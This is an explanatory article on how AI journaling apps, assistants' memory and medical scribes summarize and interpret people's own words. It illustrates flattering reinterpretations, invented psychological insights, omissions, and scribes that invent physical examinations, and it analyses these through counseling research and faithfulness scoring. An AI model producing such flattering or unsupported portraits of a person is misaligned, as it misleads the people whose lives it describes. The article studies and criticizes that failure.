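# Faithfulness when AI summarizes and interprets a person's own words about their life

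## What it means to reflect a person's words back

People give AI systems their journals, voice notes, chat histories and interview transcripts and ask for them to be summarized or interpreted. The answer may be a three-line summary of a week or a full portrait of someone's character. The person's own text or transcript is the source, and the language model uses it to produce a reflection, a statement that gives back to the person something of what they said. Counselors also use the word "reflection" for part of their work. They distinguish a simple reflection, which restates what the client said, from a complex one, which adds a guess at what the client left unsaid.

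To write a reflection, a model has to select from the source, reword what it selected, infer what the source leaves open, and judge what it means as a whole. It can go wrong at any of these steps, and the finished text doesn't show which words came from which step.

### Journals, assistants and transcripts

Journaling apps are the clearest example. In Reflection, an AI "Coach" replies inside the entry while the user is still writing. Users can also ask questions about the whole journal, such as what they have been grateful for lately, and get an answer with the dates of the entries it is based on. The app also provides weekly, monthly and annual reviews. Rosebud, a competitor, offers a weekly analysis of the user's themes, wins and "emotional landscape". It also promises to help users understand their emotional patterns and what triggers them, which goes well beyond summary because it involves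 identifying causes.

Mindsera both summarizes and interprets what its users write. Its bullet-point summaries are supposed to give the core of what the user said, and since July 2026 the app has also written weekly, monthly and yearly summaries automatically. From the same entries it builds a profile of the user on the Big Five, the standard five-trait model of personality. It also reports emotions as percentages, based on the words and phrases in each entry, and advertises this as "surfacing feelings you might have missed". But the percentages describe the text, and they are weak evidence of feelings the writer has missed when the writer tends to play things down.

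In March 2026, the digital diary Day One added AI summaries of entries, along with a feature that generates entries from conversations. Day One's *Introducing Daily Chat* explains that the user talks through the day with a chatbot, which asks things like "How did that make you feel?", and the app then turns the conversation into an entry. The company promises that "Your words stay your words", and users can edit the entry before or after they save it. But the company pitches the paid tier that includes the feature more ambitiously, as a way to capture "not just what happened, but what it meant". Once the user saves a generated entry, any later summary of it draws on text that a model partly wrote. If the model softened a phrase and the user didn't change it, a summary months later can present the softened phrase as the user's own.

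*How to use Pixel Journal on the Pixel 10*, from Android Central, says that the journal app on Google's Pixel phones tags each finished entry and generates a reflection on it without the user asking. Since the summer of 2026, these features have run partly on the phone and partly in Google's private cloud (9to5Google, 2026), and users can turn them off. The Child Mind Institute, whose journal for teenagers, Mirror, also produces summaries, gives the most modest description of such a tool. It warns that the AI may get things wrong, says that the summary "isn't meant to tell you what to think", and suggests rereading the original entry alongside the summary.

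General assistants took on the same task through memory, the feature that carries information from one conversation to the next. In October 2024, users shared a prompt asking ChatGPT for one thing they might not know about themselves. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) compared the answers to a horoscope. Six months later, OpenAI invited paying users to have ChatGPT describe the information it had about them, according to eDiscovery Today's *How ChatGPT Describes Me* (2025).

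ChatGPT's current memory system dates from June 2026. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that combines many conversations into a running account of the user, with a summary page where the user can correct it. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says that users can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, and that the summary may leave things out. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that the old memory was mostly a list of things users had asked it to keep, while the new one is a profile that rests partly on inference. This change matters most for accuracy because a wrong assumption is much harder for users to see than a wrong fact they once typed, which they can find and delete.

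AI memory also omits some subjects by design. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that Claude does not store information about subjects such as health or beliefs unless the user turns them on. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the help page for a personalized review of 2025, says that OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unprompted. These are sensible privacy rules, but they mean that a portrait drawn from memory can leave out an illness that dominated someone's year. People still want such portraits. In December 2026, the Turkish outlet TGRT Haber shared a prompt in *CHATGPT özeti için Spotify Wrapped promptu girerek 2026 yılına göz atın* (2026) that asks ChatGPT to review the year's chats and name the user's interests, goals and turning points.

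Models also process recorded conversations. Google (2023) added summaries of recorded conversations and interviews to its Recorder app, and the Reflection app now offers a voice call with its coach that is saved as text in the entry. A transcript of a conversation has at least two speakers, which allows a kind of mistake that an ordinary diary does not. Suppose an interviewer asks "Did that leave you feeling overlooked?" and the other person answers "I suppose." A summary that reads "you felt overlooked" attributes the interviewer's word to the interviewee and leaves out the interviewee's hesitation.

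### A week's diary

The following entry and the reflection on it are fictional, made up for illustration. The entry covers a week:

> "Monday: Mum rang about the house. Said I'd come Saturday. Thursday: Dan got the job I went for. Took him for a drink. I was fine about it, mostly. Saturday: Didn't go to Mum's. Told her the car was making a noise, which it was. Sunday: Ran 5k, first time since spring."

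And the reflection:

> "You set a healthy boundary with your mother, celebrated a friend's success, and got back to running, which shows your resilience. Underneath, you seem afraid of not being good enough."

It reads smoothly, and many people would be pleased to get it. Explaining what is wrong with it takes some vocabulary from research on automatic summarization.

### Faithfulness and its errors

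Faithfulness is the degree to which a reflection asserts only what the source supports, without losing or distorting anything important. To judge it, a reader breaks the reflection into claims, which are single assertions that can each be checked against the source separately. For example, "You got back to running" is a claim, and Sunday's line supports it.

The standard names for the errors come from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC news articles, four from neural networks and one from the journalist. Three trained annotators then marked any stretch of words that the article did not support. Between 73 and 79 percent of the machine summaries contained at least one stretch that all three had marked. Those models are long obsolete, so the rates don't measure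 how current ones perform.

An intrinsic error misrepresents information in the source. One article named Labour's Sadiq Khan as the likely main rival of the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, and a model's summary called Khan a "former London mayor". An extrinsic error adds a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Another model dated the same election to 2016, which is correct but appears nowhere in the article.

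The "neither supports nor contradicts" wording comes from the survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which also narrows intrinsic errors to claims that contradict the source. Maynez and colleagues' looser definition is more useful for diaries, because a reflection can misrepresent a line without flatly contradicting it. The survey also lists a subtler mistake, which is to link two correct statements in the wrong way. Its example puts the steps of developing a vaccine in the wrong order. In a diary, the mistake is more likely to be a "because" or a "which shows" that joins two things the writer only wrote down next to each other.

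Maynez and colleagues do not count a paraphrase as an error, nor anything a reader can infer from the document. The exemption for inferences does little harm when the source is an election report, but when it is the week's diary, nearly every judgment of faithfulness depends on it. Some readers would say that "I was fine about it, mostly" obviously implies the writer was hurt, while others would say the writer was mostly fine.

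The scheme also looks only at what a summary adds. The annotators had strict instructions to ignore every other aspect of quality, so a summary could leave out anything without being marked down. The paper notes that automatic tests of support have the same weakness, since the first sentence of any article always passes them. Yet the paper also defines summarizing as shortening a document "while preserving its information content", which gives a basis for a third error, omission, the loss of something in the source that matters to its meaning. Every summary drops most of its source, so somebody has to decide what matters. In the diary, there is a good case that "mostly" matters more than the rest of its sentence.

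### Why a diary is harder than a news article

Facts added to a news summary can be checked in outside sources. In the BBC study, 77 percent of the journalists' own sentences contained something the article did not support, which was no better than the machines' sentences. This was nearly always because the journalist knew more than the article contained. Maynez and colleagues reasonably accepted such additions if they were true, and had annotators look them up in Wikipedia or on Google. Annotators can't do this when a summary adds a reason why somebody did not visit their mother on Saturday. Only the person who wrote about the missed visit could confirm the reason, and they may not be sure of it.

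Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of task. In tasks such as summarizing and translating, the input holds everything the output needs, so faithfulness means agreement with the input. In tasks such as writing a story from an opening line, the model must create content, so faithfulness means agreement with general knowledge. A reflection on a diary involves both. Its summary should agree with the diary, but its insights require something the diary does not contain, and general knowledge can only supply what is true of people in general. For example, many people who lose a job to a friend doubt themselves, but that is not evidence that this diarist did.

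A diary also mixes kinds of statement that a news report keeps apart. "Dan got the job I went for" reports an event. "I was fine about it, mostly" reports a feeling and then qualifies it. "Told her the car was making a noise, which it was" records an excuse and adds that it was true. The writer may have added those last three words out of guilt, as a private joke, or just to be accurate. A journalist would attribute each statement to someone and clear up the ambiguity, but a diarist has no reason to.

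Diary writers also leave out what they already know, because they are the only intended reader. A news article would include that context for strangers. The entry does not explain what is happening with the house, whether Saturday visits are a duty or a pleasure, or who Dan is. The reflection calls him a friend, which is a fair guess, but he could equally be a colleague or a brother.

That the writer is also the reader cuts both ways. Nobody is better placed to catch a wrong fact. But the reader of a news summary wants to learn about an election, and the reader of a reflection on their own diary is often hoping to learn something about themselves, which is exactly the kind of claim they cannot check by remembering the week. (How people do respond to an AI's portrait of them is a separate matter, with its own evidence.)

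A smaller problem arises when AI updates a person's words as time passes. OpenAI gives the example of a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore, which its memory system changes to the past tense once the trip is over. This is helpful if the person went. But if the system relied only on the date, it would record a cancelled trip as a completed one. In the diary, it would turn Monday's "Said I'd come Saturday" into a visit that never took place.

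Faithfulness matters for more than accuracy because people can use such texts to make sense of their lives. The psychologist Dan McAdams has argued since the 1980s that adults do this by forming a story, which he calls narrative identity, that selects from the past, imagines a future and gives the whole some unity and purpose. The story keeps changing, and much of its content is in how the person connects events, such as which one counts as a beginning, what led to what, and what purpose a bad year served. A person's self-narrative, the story they tell about who they are and how they became so, is therefore partly a set of interpretations that a list of events can't settle. A diary is raw material for this story. The writer of the week above hasn't given it a plot and may never do so. When a model writes "which shows your resilience", or picks out the turning points of somebody's year, it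 supplies connections of this kind, and the person may keep them as part of their story.

### The faults in the example

The reflection on the week's diary has four faults when compared with the entry. It calls a broken promise and an excuse a "healthy boundary", which is a flattering reinterpretation. The word "resilience" imposes a frame (a ready-made vocabulary or story pattern that gives events their meaning) on a week in which the writer reported going for a run. The fear of "not being good enough" is an invented insight, since the entry never mentions fear or the writer's worth. The reflection also leaves out the promise to come on Saturday, the story about the car, the word "mostly", and the fact that the writer had wanted the job Dan got, and these omissions help the rest sound plausible.

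## Reflection and interpretation in counseling

Counselors reflected people's words back to them long before software could, and for roughly eighty years they have disagreed about how much a listener may add. The disagreement goes back to Carl Rogers (1902–1987), the American psychologist who founded client-centered therapy, in which the client decides what matters and what it means.

In his first book on therapy for adults, published in 1942, Rogers let the counselor say very little. Arnold (2014), in *Behind the Mirror*, describes two rules for what Rogers then called a clarification. The counselor had to base it on what the client had already said, and could use it only to sharpen an insight the client had already reached. Rogers expected therapists to notice patterns in a client's life and feel a strong urge to point them out. He told them to resist that urge because interpretation makes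 clients afraid of the counselor, and they stop talking.

Four years later, Rogers (1946), in *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, listed what a counselor should avoid: questioning, probing, blame, interpretation, advice, suggestion, persuasion and reassurance. That leaves mainly accepting what the client says and reflecting it. Rogers argued that clients know more about themselves than the therapist does and can reach "far truer and more sensitive and accurate insights than can possibly be given" to them. He thought this was fast becoming an established fact, a strong claim given that his evidence came from his own case records and a young research program.

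Even this strict kind of reflection was never word for word. Arnold discusses an example from a 1946 manual that Rogers and his student Jonathan Wallen wrote for counselors of returning soldiers. A man feels that his wife is inconsiderate, and the counselor says, "You feel that she is pretty selfish." This changes the complaint slightly, since an inconsiderate wife may just not think of her husband, while a selfish one puts herself first. The manual also warns against asking a man who is talking about his marriage how long he has been married. The question takes him away from the feeling he was expressing.

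### Testing the listener's understanding

Rogers came to dislike the word "reflection". His group recorded its sessions and could find the exact remark after which a client opened up or went flat. But this attention to wording led people to describe his therapy as repeating the client's last words, which appalled him. By 1975, he wrote in *Empathic*, "reflect" had become "a word which made me cringe".

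The same paper illustrates what Rogers wanted from a listener. A man in a group has been making vaguely negative remarks about his father. The facilitator suggests that he might be angry, and he says he doesn't think so. The facilitator tries "dissatisfied", and the man agrees doubtfully. When the facilitator offers "disappointed", the man agrees at once and adds that he has probably felt this since he was a boy. Rogers's explanation, borrowed from his collaborator Eugene Gendlin, is that the man was comparing each word with something he could feel, and only the third one fit.

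The facilitator's first guess was wrong, but it did no harm because the man could reject it. Rogers built his final account of reflection, from 1986, around this kind of correction. He said he was trying to find out whether he had understood the client, not to reflect feelings. With each response he was silently asking, "Is this the way it is in you?" The Center for Building a Culture of Empathy's *Culture of Empathy Builder*, a page of extracts from his work, quotes the new names he proposed for reflection, "Testing Understandings" and "Checking Perceptions". He knew that clients would still experience his responses as a mirror.

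An AI's written review of someone's week is worded like a reflection but usually lacks the back-and-forth of counseling. Rogers thought an insight that came to the therapist on the drive home was of limited use unless a later session gave a chance to respond to the same theme. A review that an app generates on Sunday night has much the same limitation. The user may be able to edit the review, but editing only works as a check if the user reads the review as a guess.

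In his later work, Rogers also let the listener go further than he had in 1942. The listener could put into words meanings of which the client was "scarcely aware", but not feelings of which the client was totally unaware, because that would be too threatening. This limit is hard to apply even face to face, since the listener has to judge how aware another person is, and a model with only a diary entry has much less evidence for that judgment.

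A manual for lay helpers that Gendlin co-wrote, and that Rogers quotes with approval, has a more practical rule. Listeners can usually put things in their own words, but they should keep the speaker's words "for the touchy main things". In the week's diary, "mostly" is an obvious candidate to keep.

### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is a style of counseling that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed to help people change habits such as smoking and drinking. Researchers who study it code the sessions by labeling each thing the counselor says, and they distinguish simple reflections from complex ones.

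Brown, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Generation, Distillation and Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing-Style Reflections*, give examples of simple and complex reflections. A client says, "I don't like making other people uncomfortable with my smoking." The simple reflection is nearly the same sentence with "you" in place of "I". The complex one, "You might be feeling self-conscious about your smoking," shifts from other people's discomfort to the client's own. It's a reasonable guess, but a smoker can dislike bothering others without feeling self-conscious.

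Brown and colleagues also required that a reflection neither exaggerate nor understate what the client felt. Human counselors sometimes do both on purpose. If a client says that drinking isn't really a problem, a counselor might exaggerate by answering, "So it has never caused you any trouble at all," and expect the client to object and mention some trouble. If a counselor understates by saying "you were a bit annoyed," the client might reply that he was furious. Both techniques rely on the client's reply, which a written summary doesn't get, so an understatement like "a bit annoyed" stays uncorrected.

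A summary can also push someone in a direction even if every claim in it is true. Counselors who use motivational interviewing do this deliberately. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the counselor first draws out the client's mixed feelings about changing and then strengthens the side that favors change. A counselor who summarizes a session will therefore tend to dwell on the client's reasons for changing.

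A summary of the week's diary can easily do the same thing. "You went for a new job, and you ran 5k for the first time since spring" is accurate, but it leaves out the missed visit and the lost job, so it describes someone whose life is picking up. Someone who goes to a counselor to stop smoking has at least agreed on the direction, but the diarist hasn't chosen one, so whoever writes the summary chooses it for them.

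Zhu and colleagues also describe two common ways to score such sessions, the percentage of reflections that are complex and the ratio of reflections to questions. They object that neither measures the timing or content of what the counselor says. The problem is worse for faithfulness, because a wrong guess raises the percentage of complex reflections as much as a right one.

### Interpretation and suggestion

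An interpretation goes further than a typical complex reflection by offering a hypothesis about the cause of what the person describes, the purpose it serves, or the pattern it belongs to. Interpretation is central to psychoanalysis and the psychodynamic therapies that developed from it.

Psychodynamic therapists interpret what patients say because they think people can't report everything that matters about themselves. Freud treated a patient's free associations as evidence of conflicts outside the patient's awareness, and he based his interpretations on that evidence. If someone avoids a subject because it is painful, a listener who only restates what they say will avoid it too. Similarly, a man might describe four jobs that each ended in a quarrel with his manager, and treat each quarrel as separate bad luck. A faithful restatement of all four stories could leave out the pattern, which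 may be the most useful thing to point out to him.

Rogers agreed that insight helps when the client accepts it, but he denied that the therapist had to supply it. According to Arnold, he had softened this view too by 1957, and allowed that a sensitive interpretation could convey empathy.

The main danger is suggestion, where a client comes to believe something because the therapist proposed it. Arnold traces psychoanalysts' fear of suggestion to the origins of their method in nineteenth-century hypnotism. Rogers worried more broadly about the counselor's "persuasive powers". Suggestion is hard to detect because it looks the same as a successful interpretation. In both cases, the client agrees with the therapist's explanation and then starts remembering things that fit it.

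Rogers's own example is open to this doubt. The man turned down "angry" and hesitated at "dissatisfied", so his yes to "disappointed" is more credible than if he had agreed with everything. But the facilitator supplied all three words, and all three were complaints about the man's father. As soon as the man accepted "disappointed", he applied it to his life since boyhood. We can't tell from the exchange whether he recognized an old feeling or whether the word changed how he remembered those years.

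### Three responses to the diary

Thursday's diary entry reads, "Dan got the job I went for. Took him for a drink. I was fine about it, mostly."

A simple reflection would read, "Dan got the job you went for, and you took him for a drink. You were fine about it, mostly." It adds nothing and keeps "mostly" at the end, where the writer put it. Saying "you were mostly fine" instead would make the doubt sound smaller.

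A complex reflection would be "It sounds as if part of you minded." The entry supports this fairly well, because "mostly" leaves room for some other, unspecified feeling. The writer might have felt envy, worried about money, or been embarrassed about having told people of the application. "Minded" is vague enough to cover all of these, unlike "you were hurt."

An interpretation would be, "I wonder if losing out to Dan made it hard to face your mother on Saturday, and the car gave you a way out." The entry shows only that the two events happened in the same week. The interpretation could still be right, and many readers would find it perceptive, but to support the link, a listener would need the writer's answer, or earlier weeks in which a setback came before a missed visit.

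The flawed reflection on the diary also ended with an interpretation, "Underneath, you seem afraid of not being good enough." Only the word "seem" showed that this was a guess.

### Whether reflecting helps

In 1975 Rogers called the evidence for the benefits of empathy "quite overwhelming". He cited studies of psychiatric patients, counseling clients and schoolchildren in which more understanding from the therapist or teacher was associated with better results. Measures of a therapist's empathy from as early as the second interview predicted the outcome of therapy. But most of this evidence was correlational. It also relied on clients' or outside judges' ratings of the quality of the whole relationship, so it can't show what the reflections contributed.

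*Empathic Reflections by Themselves Are Not Effective*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Robert Elliott and colleagues, reached the conclusion in its title. This is compatible with the older findings, because the number of reflections a therapist uses need not match how well they understand the client. It also fits what Rogers had argued since the late 1940s, that reflecting works only when it expresses an understanding the therapist really has. Research on empathic therapists is therefore not evidence that a journaling app's reflections will help.

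An older finding is that clients and independent judges agreed fairly well about how empathic a therapist had been, but therapists' ratings of themselves agreed poorly with both. Rogers suggested that therapists who want to improve should let their clients tell them whether they have understood. He also reported that therapists' empathy was unrelated to their diagnostic skill. If something similar holds for models, a model that is good at finding patterns in a journal may still misunderstand its writer.

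### Guessing by design

Brown and colleagues, who got the first strong results from GPT-4 on this task, wanted reflections for a chatbot that helps people stop smoking. They wrote two prompts with the help of experts in motivational interviewing. For simple reflections, they asked GPT-4 to rephrase the client's response, and for complex ones, they asked it to give "a plausible guess or assumption" about the feelings, values or reasoning behind what the client said.

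One smoker, asked what they liked least about smoking, answered, "That I have to hide it from my family." The simple reflection was that the smoker felt the need to keep the habit secret from their family. Even this reflection turns "have to" into a feeling. The complex reflection was "You're feeling guilty and secretive about your smoking habit." The smoker had not mentioned guilt, and might have been hiding the habit just to avoid an argument.

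The prompt also required a statement rather than a question, and instructed GPT-4 not to always begin with "it seems like" or "it sounds like". The second instruction was presumably meant to stop the chatbot from repeating itself, but counselors use those phrases to signal that they are guessing. An earlier version of the chatbot followed a reflection with "Did that make sense?", but a client can answer yes even when the reflection is wrong about them.

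Human reviewers judged 61 simple and 61 complex reflections from GPT-4 and found that all of them followed the principles of motivational interviewing. They classed 97 percent of the simple reflections as simple and 87 percent of the complex ones as complex. The reviewers had read the standard textbook and taken some coursework, but none of them was the smoker, so they could judge whether a guess about what the smoker meant was plausible but not whether it was true.

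### How newer models conduct a session

Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), in *Move by Move*, compared newer models with human therapists in August 2026. All eight researchers work at Sword Health, a digital health company, some of them alongside university posts. With licensed psychologists, they sorted what therapists do into ten "moves". A therapist can:

- check how the therapy itself is going
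- set goals
- ask questions
- show shared understanding
- strengthen the client's readiness to change
- interpret
- challenge a belief
- explain how something works
- plan an action
- practice a skill with the client

"Shared understanding" covers reflecting, paraphrasing and validating "without adding a new explanatory claim". "Interpret" means offering the therapist's own hypothesis about meaning, function, cause or pattern.

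Five other licensed psychologists, each with more than six years of independent practice, then labeled 2,620 therapist turns, 868 from 19 transcripts of human therapy and the rest from simulated sessions. The study measured the psychologists' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.710 for questions and 0.652 for shared understanding, but only 0.454 for interpretation.

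The low figure for interpretation probably reflects a real difficulty in telling interpretation from restatement. Rare labels tend to produce lower agreement values, and interpretation was much rarer than shared understanding. But the psychologists agreed better on several moves that were even rarer than interpretation, including goal setting (0.578) and explaining how something works (0.584).

The coding manual classifies anything that extends what the client made explicit as interpretation, even on a small scale, but it classifies naming or "labeling the experience" as shared understanding. "You might be feeling self-conscious," said to the smoker, could therefore be coded as either, though in motivational interviewing it is plainly a reflection.

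For the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra each received a human session up to a certain point and wrote the therapist's next turn. In a second experiment, the models led whole sessions with 40 fictional clients played by another model. A language model classifier labeled all the turns, and its labels matched the psychologists' about as well as the psychologists' matched each other's. The table gives the percentage of turns that contained each move, averaged over the three models.

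| Move | Human therapists | Models continuing human sessions | The same, with tools | Models leading simulated sessions | The same, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 27.4 | 64.4 | 44.1 | 46.0 | 43.2 |
| Shared understanding | 56.6 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 49.4 |
| Interpretation | 3.4 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |

Models that continued a human session asked questions more than twice as often as the therapists did, and showed shared understanding about a third as often. In one session, the client said her marriage had recently ended and she felt very down and anxious. The therapist proposed starting with the depression. Of 16 model replies, 14 only asked a question, such as how long ago the divorce had happened, which is almost exactly the question Rogers and Wallen warned counselors about in 1946.

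The real gap is probably smaller than the measured one. The human sessions were spoken, and the classifier counted a lone "okay" as shared understanding. Therapists often say such things aloud, but a model writing a text message has no reason to. The models' instructions also limited each turn to two sentences and one thing, and allowed a turn to be a single question.

When the models had a human therapist's turns to follow, they interpreted less than the therapist did, although GLM 5.2 came close to the human rate. When they led the session, they interpreted in about one turn in seven, roughly four times the human rate. Baldo and colleagues suggest that the models may have played the clinician more strongly when they had no real session to follow, but call this inconclusive. The prompt's instructions to explore underlying emotions and "connect to patterns" may have contributed.

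The human figure comes from transcripts of cognitive and behavioral therapies, so it is not a norm for all therapy. Psychodynamic sessions would presumably contain more interpretation. Baldo and colleagues say they are describing differences, not judging which style is better.

A journaling app is closer to the second experiment, because no human therapist has set the tone before the model replies. The comparison is loose, since an app's model may have quite different instructions and a diarist doesn't answer every two sentences. But it gives some reason to expect more interpretation from a model working alone than the first experiment would suggest. (Whether a model ought to interpret at all is a further question.)

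Baldo and colleagues also tried to steer the models by offering the ten moves as tools. Before each turn, the model had to call at least one tool, which named a move and returned advice on how to carry it out. This brought the models' mix of moves closer to the therapists', reducing the average gap across all the moves from 7.8 percentage points to 4.2. Putting the same definitions in the prompt only reduced it to 7.3. GPT 5.6 Terra changed most and Claude Sonnet 4.6 least. The tools also made it more likely that at least one of four attempts would match the human therapist's move. When a match required a label that most of the psychologists had chosen, the rate rose from 55 to 63 percent.

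The tool for shared understanding includes a test that would be useful for any reflection: "Could the person have said this about themselves?" If the model is adding something the person did not say or does not yet see, it should use the interpretation tool. The diarist could easily have said "part of me minded". But to apply the test, the model has to judge what another person already sees, which was also the difficulty with Rogers's limit. The test also only determines which tool the model should use, so the model is still free to interpret. In the sessions that the models led, they interpreted in 14.3 percent of turns both with and without the tools.

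## Misstatement and omission in summaries of what someone said

Much of any reflection on a diary consists of claims about what the person said and did. A reader who has the diary can check these one at a time, though it may not contain enough to settle whether an interpretation is right. Researchers already check summaries of news articles and medical appointments this way, and the procedure needs few changes for a diary.

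### Checking in both directions

The checker first splits the summary into claims. For example, "You set a healthy boundary with your mother" contains two claims, that the writer set a boundary and that the boundary was healthy. If the checker gave the whole sentence a single verdict, it could not record that only one of the claims was right.

The checker then tests each claim against the source, either by reading or with an automatic method such as an entailment model. An entailment model takes two pieces of text and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. These outcomes correspond roughly to a supported claim, an intrinsic error and an extrinsic error.

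Another method, question answering, uses a program to turn the claim into a question, answer it from the source alone, and compare the answer with the claim. The result depends heavily on the question's wording. "What did you do when Dan got the job?" gets the answer "took him for a drink", which leaves open whether this was a celebration. "Whose success did you celebrate?" presupposes a celebration, so the answer "Dan's" would let the claim pass.

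The most flexible method is to use a general language model as a judge. The model receives the source, the summary and instructions, and returns a verdict or score.

Whichever method the checker uses, the result is a ratio:

support = supported claims / all claims

Support only measures what the summary added or changed. To find out what it lost, the checker works in the other direction, by dividing the source into units, deciding which of them matter, and looking for each one in the summary:

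coverage = source units kept / source units that matter

A summary can do well on one ratio and badly on the other. "You ran 5k on Sunday" has perfect support but covers only one of the eight sentences in the week's diary. A copy of the whole diary would score perfectly on both, so the ratios are only useful for comparing summaries of similar length.

### Scoring the diary

The reflection on the week's diary makes about six claims:

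1. You set a boundary with your mother.
2. The boundary was healthy.
3. You celebrated a friend's success.
4. You got back to running.
5. This shows your resilience.
6. You seem afraid of not being good enough.

A strict scorer would accept only the fourth, giving a support of 1/6, or 17 percent. Even that one fails if the writer had been running shorter distances all summer. A more lenient scorer would also accept the third, because buying a drink for someone who has just got a job is usually a way to celebrate, and support would rise to 2/6, or 33 percent. The strict scorer could reply that the drink might have been good manners, and that the entry never calls Dan a friend.

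The scorers could also disagree about the fifth claim. Someone who loses a job to Dan, buys him a drink and goes for a run that weekend has arguably coped well, and Maynez and colleagues' rule allows anything a reader can infer from the document. If the lenient scorer accepts resilience on those grounds, support rises to 50 percent, three times the other scorer's figure, even though both read the same entry carefully.

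The score also depends on how the scorer splits the claims. The third claim could become three: Dan succeeded, Dan is a friend, and you celebrated. The strict scorer would have to accept that Dan succeeded, so support would rise from 1/6 (about 17 percent) to 2/8 (25 percent) without the scorer changing their mind.

For coverage, the entry's eight sentences make convenient units.

| Sentence in the entry | What the reflection keeps | Strict scorer | Lenient scorer |
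|---|---|---|---|
| Mum rang about the house. | Nothing | Lost | Lost |
| Said I'd come Saturday. | Nothing | Lost | Lost |
| Dan got the job I went for. | Someone succeeded | Lost | Kept |
| Took him for a drink. | "Celebrated" | Lost | Kept |
| I was fine about it, mostly. | Nothing | Lost | Lost |
| Didn't go to Mum's. | "A healthy boundary" | Lost | Lost |
| Told her the car was making a noise, which it was. | Nothing | Lost | Lost |
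| Ran 5k, first time since spring. | Getting back to running | Kept | Kept |

If all eight sentences matter, coverage is 1/8 (13 percent) for the strict scorer and 3/8 (38 percent) for the lenient one. But a scorer who thinks the week was about the mother and the job might count only five: the promise, the lost job, "mostly", the missed visit and the car. That excludes the run, the only sentence the strict scorer counted as covered, so strict coverage falls to zero. The writer might object that Sunday's run was the best hour of a bad month, and nothing in the entry contradicts that.

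Neither ratio measures how serious an error is. Moving the run from Sunday to Saturday would lower the reflection's support as much as inventing a fear would.

### How often summaries of conversations go wrong

The most useful current figures come from medicine, where doctors use AI scribes to record appointments and draft clinical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a companion study that put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Of the 565 notes, 31.3 percent had at least one verified failure. The figure was 24.8 percent after excluding invented identity details and dates, which a real patient record would have supplied. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication.

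These figures are the share of notes with at least one failure, including omissions, so they don't measure the share of claims that are unsupported. They may not apply to journals either, because a diary has no medication list to summarize incorrectly.

In one of the failures, two of the three scribes added a plausible inference to their notes. The consultations were by telephone, but the scribes rewrote the patient's history as findings from a physical examination. Doctors' notes often include an examination, so the addition looks normal. "Celebrated a friend's success" also looks normal, because people usually do that when a friend gets a job.

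Omissions seem to be more common than additions. Fox and colleagues cite three earlier audits of AI scribes, in which people checked the notes and found that omissions made up between 54 and 86 percent of all errors. (Summaries of life stories have omissions and changes of tone of their own, and other research covers how often models assert facts about a person without evidence.)

Human note-takers also leave things out. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes written by clinicians, from two public collections, with the transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The standard is strict, since a good note leaves some things out on purpose. In the collection with more discrepancies, 56 percent were missing facts. Outright errors were the next most common, followed by what the researchers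 call hardened uncertainty, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" becomes a definite diagnosis. A summary of the diary would make the same mistake if it dropped "mostly" and said "you were fine about it".

AI notes may keep more than human ones on some subjects. Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* describes a study of notes from 20,302 annual checkups, of which an AI scribe wrote 5,076. The AI's notes were more likely to include psychiatric symptoms than notes written by a human scribe or by the clinician during the visit. This suggests better coverage, but it doesn't establish that the patients had mentioned every symptom in the notes.

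### Judges that miss what is absent

Checking every summary against its source is slow, so companies that produce many summaries tend to rely on a model to judge them. Fox and colleagues, who use such a model in production, tested whether these models can find omissions.

The researchers started with notes that they had checked and repaired against lists of facts from the transcripts. They then made copies with a single error each, removing a fact in 293 and adding or altering one in 202. A judge scored each flawed copy and its original. The researchers counted how often the flawed copy got the lower score, with a tie counting as half, so that guessing would give 50 percent.

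The researchers tried eight versions of the judge, varying whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The judges ranked the two notes correctly 79 to 94 percent of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when a fact was missing. The main tests used a GPT model, but a Gemini model showed the same gap in the two versions the researchers repeated with it.

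Outside an experiment, the judge is given one note, with no perfect copy to compare it with, and has to decide whether to flag it. The prompt for the researchers' own production judge included the line "omissions are NOT errors", and they tested the judge with three wordings of the prompt.

| How the prompt treats omissions | Notes with an omission that the judge flagged | Complete notes that the judge flagged by mistake |
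|---|---|---|
| "omissions are NOT errors" | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| That line deleted | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| An instruction to report omissions added | 25.6% | 12.1% |

With the line deleted, the judge flagged notes with a missing fact hardly more often than complete ones. Telling it to look for omissions roughly doubled the detection rate without increasing false alarms, but it still missed three out of four. Someone who gives an assistant their diary and a summary and asks only whether the summary is accurate can probably expect results like those in the second row. Asking what the summary left out is better, but being told that nothing is missing is still weak evidence that the summary is complete.

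These judges had to answer without extended reasoning, though current models often reason at length. In a separate test, a large reasoning budget raised a plain judge's score on omissions in the paired comparison from 57 to 67 percent. It also improved detection of added and altered facts, so the gap between detecting those and detecting omissions didn't close.

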